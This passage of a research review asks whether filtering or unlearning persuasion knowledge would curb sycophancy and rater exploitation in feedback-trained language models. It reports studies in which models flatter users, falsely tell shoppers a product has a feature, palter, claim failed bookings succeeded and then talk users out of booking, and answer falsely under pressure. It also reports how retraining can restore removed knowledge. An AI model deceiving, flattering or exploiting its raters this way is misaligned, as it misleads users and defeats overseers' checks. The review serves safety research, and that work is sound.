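The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, more agreeable. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

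The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

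Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company had used users' approval both to train the model and to check it, which is a practical example of the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

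OpenAI blamed the rewards and did not suggest that the update had taught GPT-4o new persuasion techniques. But this was an early assessment, and several things had changed at once, including the data, so we can't use the episode to separate the effects of the ratings from those of the other changes.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more exact account of how rewards can have this effect. Suppose that a user's question contains a false belief. Some of the model's possible answers agree with the belief and others correct it. The important quantity is the difference between their average scores:

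Δ = average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers

The averages are over the answers the model would give before feedback training. Shapira and colleagues prove that a small amount of training to raise these scores makes the model agree more often if Δ is positive and less often if it is negative. With heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

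To see how often Δ is positive, they added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection to factual questions. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where Δ was positive and less often on the others. Choosing among answers doesn't change the language model, so the increase can't have come from newly learned persuasion. The reward model picked agreeable answers that the language model could already write.

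A model needs some knowledge of people to agree with them, because it has to recognise what they believe. But any model that can follow a conversation has that knowledge, and Yao and colleagues found that pretrained models already defer to users' claims. Removing the literature on influence would probably not change this.

According to Shapira and colleagues, human preferences could make Δ positive in two ways. A rater may prefer a reply that seems supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's misconception and mark the wrong answer as right. In the second case, the model doesn't have to persuade anyone, since the rater was mistaken before reading the answer.

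Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people prefer agreement when they ask for personal advice. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In three experiments, 2,405 participants either discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot or imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated those replies as higher in quality.

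In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, so that some sounded warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, whereas whether the reply agreed with them had a large effect on both. The content of the reply seems to have mattered more than any skill in delivering it. However, the experiment tested only one aspect of style, and none of these experiments trained a model on the participants' ratings.

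Telling customers what they want to hear is a similar strategy. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping assistants that had product information the customer couldn't see. The customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled whether the cheapest product had it. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction, and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

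Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about the products from the probabilities it gave to different answers. They found that its claims had become much less closely tied to those beliefs, so it had not simply become confused about the products. The model didn't need to know any sales techniques to do this, because it only had to answer yes.

RLHF also led to more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its risks. Paltering is more likely than false claims to depend on knowledge of persuasion, since it helps to anticipate what the customer will conclude from the omission. But the evidence that paltering increased is weaker than the evidence for the false claims. A language model identified the paltering, and people often disagreed with each other when Liang and colleagues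 asked them to label the same kinds of misleading language.

Raters' judgements can also be unreliable without any manipulation by the model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that many people have only a weak grasp of which text they preferred and why. Random mistakes would mostly add noise to the reward, but feedback training can reward anything that regularly influences uncertain choices, whether or not the model has learned why it works.

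### How much a perfect removal could change

If developers could remove all persuasion knowledge, explicit and implicit, and leave everything else intact, the misleading programs would probably stay much the same. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose by about 18 percentage points for programs and 24 for questions. The increase for programs, which needed no psychology, was about three quarters of the increase for questions, which may have drawn on rhetoric. The tasks and raters differed and the question-answering setup was flawed, so the ratio isn't a reliable estimate for RLHF in general. But it suggests that models can exploit raters substantially without persuasion knowledge.

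Most of the agreement with users and the false assurances to customers would probably remain as well. Removal could affect convincing inventions, selective quotation, disguised fallacies, paltering (misleading people with true statements) and some of the more indirect ways of steering users. These methods probably account for a minority of the exploitation seen in these studies, and even a perfect removal would probably weaken them without eliminating them.

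The share could be larger for current models. The training experiments mostly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, although Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in models with up to 27 billion. A more capable model may be better at judging what will convince a particular person, and might use that ability where a small model would only agree. It may also be better at the task itself, so it would have less need to mislead anyone.

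Removing some methods could also make a model use others more. Williams and colleagues saw this when they used a second language model to discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the chatbot had been telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped this, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If developers removed persuasion knowledge, feedback training might similarly produce more agreement or more plain falsehoods.

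But the same example suggests how removal could be useful alongside other measures. The second model caught the false confirmations but often missed the discouraging remarks. If the chatbot had been unable to find a subtle alternative, discarding the harmful conversations might have been enough. Removing persuasion knowledge could therefore help more than the share of exploitation that relies on it suggests, if it took away the methods that automated checks tend to miss. Nobody has tested this combination, and the booking example may be too simple to support much hope, because a model could learn to mention bad weather from almost any conversation about travel.

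## How well has filtering pretraining data removed other kinds of knowledge?

Researchers have filtered text about biology, medicine, weapons and a few other subjects out of pretraining data, then tested what models trained on the rest knew. In most cases the models lost much of the target knowledge and kept nearly everything else. This is the best evidence available on whether developers can find and lastingly remove a kind of knowledge from text. But almost all of it concerns factual subjects, so it may apply less well to persuasion, which is partly a skill.

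### Building a filter

*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, filtered pretraining data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers took their definition of that knowledge from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to such weapons but harmless in itself. WMDP-Bio's creators also supply 24,453 scientific papers that contain this knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology, which the researchers used as labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

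The same knowledge can appear on the web in other forms, so the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also had a larger model label about 75,000 ordinary web documents.

Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would take too much computation, so the filter starts with a word list. A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms from the papers, and a simple program counted how many of them each document contained. About 92% of the pretraining documents had fewer than two and were kept without further checks. In a test that included web documents, the list caught 98% of the target documents (its recall), but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless (its precision was 44%).

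A small classifier then scored the flagged documents from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed those that scored above about 0.01. They set this threshold low because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing dangerous ones. The filter removed about 5% of the documents used in the last stage of pretraining, and a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version without the classifier, which removed every document the word list had flagged.

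Finally, they trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text, with the same design and number of tokens, and tested them on both the forget and retain domains. A filter that lowers scores in both domains may only have made the model worse overall.

### Models without biological threat knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. On the multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model was right 43% of the time and the filtered models 34–37%, where guessing would give 25%. When the models judged each possible answer separately, filtering lowered accuracy from 36% to 24–27%, which is about chance. Average scores on general tests hardly changed, at 56.1% without filtering and 55.5–57.9% with it.

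The researchers had to fix the question set because its flaws could make a successful filter look like a failure. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, and three other language models could answer almost a third of the questions from the options alone. The multiple-choice figures above exclude those questions.

The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them on papers from the forget set for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

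Filtering removed facts from the models' memory, but the models could still read and apply those facts when they were in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract.

This limit may be more serious for persuasion than for biology. A conversation often supplies much of what a persuader needs, such as what the other person believes and which arguments they have already rejected. In the lease example, the quotation that misled the rater came from the lease itself.

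### Anthropic's smaller effect

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of finding this information by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

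On the weapons questions, filtering reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance was again 25%, so the researchers measured the effect on the part above chance:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

After filtering, Anthropic's model lost a third of its above-chance accuracy on the filtered subject. Its scores for general knowledge, prose, code, chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between about a third and a half of above-chance accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, and nearly all of it when the model judged each answer separately. Anthropic's model knew little about the subject to begin with, so there was less to remove.

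Chen and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the documents that the small classifier flagged, which should have made the filter more accurate. But the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect their F1 scores were misleading because language models had written the test documents, which differ from real web pages. They also thought the definition of harm might be too subtle to put into simple instructions. Both problems could easily arise with persuasion, where people may disagree about whether a text is manipulative. Developers would have to train a model on the filtered text to find out whether their classifier worked.

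### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medical knowledge without losing too much harmless text. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, partly because GPT-2 had learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. If a model can learn that much from short passages, a filter that removes whole documents has to discard a lot of harmless text to catch them all.

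The tokens have to be labelled first, which would be very slow by hand. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They selected 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activity, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes less compute to run and consists of two small models, one reading forwards and the other backwards. The words on both sides of a token matter because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

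The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They mostly measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts a text less accurately. When a token filter and a document filter made models equally worse at predicting medical papers, the token filter harmed their predictions of biology papers less.

They expressed the size of the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

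When medical tokens were replaced with a placeholder, the largest model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and its answers to common health questions were about ten times less likely to be correct. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores dipped slightly in biology but not in unrelated subjects.

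Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same in models of up to 5 billion parameters when they filtered out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Larger models fell further behind on the filtered subjects and stayed close to normal on the rest. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very large models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also lists whether larger models will need more extensive filtering as an open question.

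### What bad labels cost

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of a worse classifier by randomly reversing some of its labels. A few extra errors made the filter much less effective when the labels were fairly accurate, but mattered less when the labels were already poor. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so the 7000-fold slowdown did not depend on perfect labels.

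A developer with a weak classifier can lower its threshold so that the filter removes nearly all of the medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. The researchers found that lowering the threshold works but makes models somewhat worse at everything. They also found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents did almost as well as one trained on token labels.

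That last result is encouraging for persuasion, because it is easier to label an article as manipulative than to label its individual words. But the method worked in medicine partly because medical documents are full of medical words, such as "catheter", which a classifier can learn to identify from many labelled documents. It is less clear what a classifier would learn from a thousand manipulative appeals, which have few distinctive words.

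### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Removing a subject from pretraining data might make it harder to teach a model how to behave when the subject comes up. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer other questions normally. The model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

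The researchers think token filtering made the task easy because the model only had to tell words it had trained on from words it had not, which did not require understanding medicine. As evidence, they found that filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

If this explanation is right, a persuasion filter would probably not bring the same benefit. Rathi and Radford point out that a model filtered for toxic text will still have seen the words of an insult in harmless contexts, so the insult won't be unfamiliar. Similarly, a model that had never seen a sales pitch with a false deadline would still have seen the words "only", "today" and "left" elsewhere.

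### How cheaply the knowledge comes back

The 7000-fold slowdown comes from comparing two ways of training a model from scratch, so it doesn't measure the work needed to restore the knowledge. A filtered model can catch up much faster if someone trains it on the missing text.

*DETER* repeated the medical experiment and measured this with models of about a billion parameters, trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. After document filtering, a model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. After token filtering, it needed about 230,000. Both amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. This may be partly because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, but has to learn particular facts to answer exam questions. The two studies also used different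 models and filters, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the difference in tests.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others, with larger effects in larger models. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and this cost at most about $80 in computing time even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The researchers estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text.

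O'Brien and colleagues had expected obtaining the text to be the main obstacle, since creating the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000. Persuasive text is free and abundant, so this obstacle would not stop someone who wanted to undo a persuasion filter. However, all of these tests involve deliberately retraining the model on what the filter removed. Feedback training does not do that, so it might be a less severe test of a persuasion filter.

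Slow relearning also may not prove that a model lacks knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rescale some of a model's parameters without changing its outputs. After this rescaling, the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* relearned more slowly than the filtered one. A model's resistance to retraining therefore depends partly on how its parameters are scaled, as well as on what it doesn't know. This objection doesn't affect the tests of the filtered model's knowledge before retraining.

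### Knowledge and capability

Rathi and Radford's classifier identifies text about medicine. They write that a filter would ideally remove the text that improves a model's capability on medical tasks, which may not be the same text. Their results suggest that the two kinds of text mostly overlap in medicine, but some text that improves capability may contain no medical knowledge and get past the filter.

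Models can learn to pick sensible replies to check in chess from games that contain no checks. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on records of games in which no king was ever in check. They then showed the models new games up to the first check and had them rank the legal replies. The top-ranked reply was the one the player had chosen in 65–68% of the games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games.

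The models had not fully learned that a player must deal with a check. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal left the replies in the text but did not train the model to predict them. That model gave about half of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check. When the researchers restored the missing training, the models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed, not counting a short warm-up. Models that were better at the rest of chess needed less data. The researchers found similar results with a programming language in a 7-billion-parameter model, and they conclude that filtering delays a capability rather than preventing it.

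The chess result is the most worrying one for the persuasion proposal. A model might learn how to suit an argument to a listener from the ordinary writing that a filter leaves in place, much as the chess models learned to choose a good move. It might lack only the names of the techniques, and a little feedback might be enough to supply those. But chess has fixed rules and a clear record of every move, so we can't infer from chess how much a language model would learn about persuasion in this way.

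In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers removed every unsafe picture from the training data of image generators, but 23.1% of the outputs from a model trained on real photographs were still unsafe. They attribute this to the model's ability to combine elements of safe pictures into unsafe ones. A manipulative message can similarly consist of sentences that are each harmless on their own.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts because they come from a small part of the training text, whereas a propensity, such as a readiness to write toxic text or go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on such facts. Persuasion involves both precise facts and propensities, and the habit of agreeing with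 raters is a propensity.

### What developers say they filter

Since 2025, several developers have reported filtering their pretraining data, mostly in a few sentences. OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the data for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. It reused filters for weapons information that it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how people might misuse gpt-oss, adds that the company cut the text from several biology datasets by about half. For GPT-5, OpenAI says it filtered out personal information and harmful or sensitive content, including sexual material involving minors.

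A more recent example is Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from the American company Reflection. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise explicit content, but left filters for individual harms to future work. Developers of biological models have removed more specific content. Maiwald and colleagues report that Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without many viral proteins.

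None of these descriptions mentions persuasion or manipulation. A developer could still be filtering some of it, because "harmful content" could include some propaganda or fraud. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that developers did not say exactly what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Reflection's account doesn't include these details either.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic made the developer proposal closest to removing knowledge of persuasion, but did not test it. They suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive people, sabotage work or exploit flaws in its reward, along with texts that encourage such behaviour. Exploiting raters is one way of exploiting a flawed reward, so this would cover a small part of the persuasion proposal. It would leave in the much larger literature on how people influence each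 other.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences for models that anyone can download and modify. But it notes that researchers have not established which training content produces which capabilities, and advises developers not to rely on filtering alone.

### Why these subjects suited a filter

Biology and medicine have specialized vocabularies. Few people write "gamma herpesvirus" or "Newcastle disease virus" unless they are discussing virology, so a simple word list could approve 92% of the documents in *Deep Ignorance* while missing only 2% of its test targets. The protein researchers had an even easier task because a public database records which organism each sequence comes from.

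The knowledge is also concentrated in a few places. PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, supplied the WMDP papers and many of the examples for Rathi and Radford's classifier. Researchers could collect thousands of reliable examples without first deciding what counts as medicine. They could also check the result with exam questions that have known answers, which let them distinguish a model that lacked the knowledge from one that had it but did not use it.

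Explicit persuasion knowledge has some of these advantages. Textbooks on judgement and decision-making use terms such as "loss aversion", and students take exams on the material. Advertisements and flattering letters have no special vocabulary, can appear almost anywhere, and teach things that are hard to test with multiple-choice questions.

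## Can the knowledge be removed after training, or confined to part of the model?

If a filter misses something, developers have to pretrain the model again to correct the mistake. Unlearning the material after training would take much less compute, and developers could repeat it if the first attempt left something behind. They could also assign a subject to one part of the network before pretraining and delete that part afterwards. Researchers have tried both methods on biology and other factual subjects, and a few have tried to use unlearning to remove behaviours such as sycophancy.

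### Two methods of unlearning

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training for the text that a model should forget. It keeps the model's loss low on the retain set but raises it on the forget set. Developers minimise

L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

where L_forget and L_retain are the model's losses on the two sets, and α determines how much weight the developers give to preserving other knowledge. If the forget set consisted of sales manuals and the retain set of encyclopaedia articles, each step would make the model slightly worse at continuing a sales manual while keeping it good at continuing an article. When α is zero, nothing protects the other knowledge, and researchers call the method gradient ascent.

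Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, interferes with the model's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token and passes to the next layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. They keep an unchanged copy of the model for comparison, then pick a layer and a random direction u. Training minimises L_forget + α × L_retain, but the two terms now measure distances:

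L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens of the retain set

Here h(t) is the representation of token t at the chosen layer, h₀(t) is its representation in the unchanged copy, and c is a scaling factor. The first term pushes the representation of every token in hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers receive little useful information. The second term keeps the representations of harmless text close to their original values. Li and colleagues found they needed to change only the chosen layer and the two before it.

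RMU reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad set of exam questions fell by only one point, but it lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the exam subjects closest to the removed material. The researchers used Wikipedia text as the retain set because text too similar to the forget set tended to teach the model the hazardous material again. Developers unlearning manipulation would face the same difficulty if they put honest persuasion in the retain set to protect it.

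Li and colleagues acknowledged that a method that changes three layers may hide knowledge more than remove it. They did not consider later retraining a threat for companies that keep their models on their own servers, because these companies can apply unlearning as the last step before release. But under this proposal, developers would have to apply unlearning to persuasion before feedback training, and the removal would have to survive that training.

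### Testing whether the knowledge has gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. It needs facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. The researchers divide the facts into five groups and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four groups and test it on the fifth. Learning about Juan Carlos can't teach a model about Pac-Man, so if the model can now answer questions about the fifth group, it must have had the facts all along. The measure is

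recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts to be unlearned came from dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% after retraining. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, most of the dates came back.

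According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed. This is a serious problem for any plan that puts feedback training after unlearning, since even feedback on cookery questions might bring some of the knowledge back.

A low score before retraining can also be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that produced the lowest scores before retraining also had the largest rebounds after it. RMU brought Zephyr-7B close to chance, but the model regained 28 percentage points when retrained. Some of a rebound can come from repairing general damage to the model rather than recovering the removed knowledge. Gradient ascent had damaged the same model so badly that retraining raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%,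 which explains part of its 17-point gain on the forget set.

### The birthday correction

Deeb and Roger's fourth dataset consisted of invented people and their birth years. No model could know these facts from pretraining, so they first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. In an early version of the study, retraining recovered these facts as well. A reviewer's question led them to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods seemed to have removed most of the information. RMU still failed to remove it.

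The correction suggests that researchers who teach a model some facts and then make it unlearn them may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining. Researchers studying persuasion could easily make this mistake. If they taught a model a few invented sales techniques and then made it unlearn them, that would be little evidence that they could remove what it had already learned from millions of advertisements.

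The result can also be read more hopefully. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If feedback training does too, developers might find it easier to remove the habits it adds than the underlying knowledge. But one dataset of birthdays is weak evidence for this.

Their test also can't measure skills, because it requires material that can be divided into independent parts, so they had to remove skill-based questions from WMDP. They could test whether a model had forgotten the findings of particular experiments on anchoring, for example. But if they retrained a model on charity appeals and it then wrote better sales letters, they couldn't tell whether it had recovered an old skill or learned a new one.

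### Stronger unlearning in 2026

Unlearning has improved considerably since then. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how a model's representations vary from one text to another. A few directions account for most of the variation because they carry information that many texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed these directions and that retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change. Changes in directions that account for less of the variation survived retraining better.

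They therefore subtract the prominent directions before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training acts mainly on what is specific to the forget set. Their strongest version also uses a technique from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), also based on the assumption that representations common to many texts are probably irrelevant to the fact being removed. The table shows the results of Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B.

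| Subject | Original accuracy | After RMU and retraining | After the strongest version and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 26.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 31.6% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 30.9% |

With the new method, general exam scores stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the original 65.1%, whereas RMU reduced them to between 45.5% and 56.8%. Deeb and Roger's finding that no method could halve the recovered accuracy therefore no longer holds.

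Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, reached a similar conclusion with a slightly different method, which removes the most prominent directions from the weight gradients (the adjustments that training would make to the model's parameters). After retraining, their method still reduced the probability of the target answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods, in every combination of three models and five datasets. Putting examples of the forgotten answers in the prompt brought back very little of what the model had forgotten.

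These results may not hold up against a more determined attempt to restore the knowledge. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained models that had unlearned hazardous biology, trying many learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. None of the unlearning methods it tested prevented relearning. But the study came out before the two newer methods. It also used the original WMDP questions, some of which share information, so the retraining may have taught the models some of the answers again. As with filtering, feedback training may be a milder test than deliberate retraining.

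### Unlearning a habit

Sondej and colleagues also tried to remove two tendencies, sycophancy and a willingness to assist with cruelty to animals. They paired each bad answer with a harmless one to the same prompt or in a similar context, so that the model would lose the behaviour but keep its knowledge of the topic. Because models often suppress such behaviour by default, the researchers first attached a temporary add-on that brought it out. Skipping this step made the removal 14% to 66% less effective for these two tendencies and for facts about real people.

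Their method beat the older ones on both tendencies, but its effect was much weaker on abuse than on biology. After retraining, the probability of each token in the abusive answers was only about 13% lower than in a model that had unlearned nothing. Sondej and colleagues point out that these reductions multiply, so a 50-token answer would keep only about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001). That is correct for one exact wording, but the model could still write an equally abusive answer in other words. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) measures toxicity more directly, by comparing how toxic the model's own writing is before and after an attempt to undo the unlearning.

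Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, aim to keep a model's knowledge but remove the link between pressure to please the user and false answers. They call a model deceptive when it asserts something it does not believe. For example, one of their models knew that Concorde was assembled in Filton but agreed with a user who named another place, because its instructions told it to please the user. Removing its knowledge of where Concorde was assembled would make this model worse.

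Tang and Khanna collect questions that a model answers correctly in a neutral setting and falsely under pressure. Training the model to give its neutral answer under pressure as well removed nearly all the deception, but the model learned to disregard its instructions altogether, including harmless ones and requests to keep a secret. Their own method puts a short passage before the model's reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and states a decision to answer on the merits. It also trains the model to keep following harmless instructions. On two models with 32 billion parameters, deception fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, and the models followed other instructions about as well as before.

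This approach seems better suited to reducing sycophantic agreement than to removing knowledge of persuasion. But ten training steps on deceptive answers could restore most of the deception. The same training was much less effective at making a model give in on questions where it had originally stood firm, so part of the old habit had evidently remained and was easy to revive. Tang and Khanna could make the model resist those ten steps, but it then became worse at using its instructions. Training with a reward that favours agreement could push the model in the same direction for far more than ten steps.

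### Reserving part of the network

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to avoid the problem of finding knowledge in a finished model by controlling where the model stores it. In selective gradient masking, developers reserve a small part of every layer for one subject before pretraining starts. They sort the training text into three groups and treat each differently:

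- Text that a classifier labels as the target subject passes through the whole network, but only the reserved part learns from it.
- Text that developers are confident they want to keep passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the normal way.

After pretraining, the developers delete the reserved part by setting it to zero. The target text has had much less influence on the rest of the model, even though it was in the training data throughout.

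Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia. The target was biology, whose articles made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science.

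When the models predicted text on other subjects equally well, the model with the deleted part was worse at biology than either filtered model. Filtering out only biology also made the model slightly worse at neighbouring subjects such as medicine, and the stricter filter did more damage there. Selective masking did more damage to those subjects than the biology-only filter but less than the stricter one. It also slowed general learning by the equivalent of about 5–6% of the computation.

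The researchers then retrained each model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The model with the deleted part and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens, and the model trained without biology articles needed 85 million. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. A filter leaves unlabelled biology in the training text, and the model learns from all of it. With selective masking, the reserved part of the model already handles biology, so it tends to absorb much of what the unlabelled text teaches. Shilov and colleagues measured this by targeting Spanish in a set of English and Spanish children's stories. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the remaining network learned as much from those 144 million tokens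 as an ordinary model would from about 1 million. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage in models with 800 million parameters. Their method adds a separate module for each subject instead of reserving part of the existing network. When half the labels were missing, a filtered model predicted the forbidden subjects as well as a normal model would after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for a model with modules. Developers can also leave a module in place for users who need it, so one training run could produce an ordinary chatbot and a version for people who study manipulation.

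### How separable persuasion is

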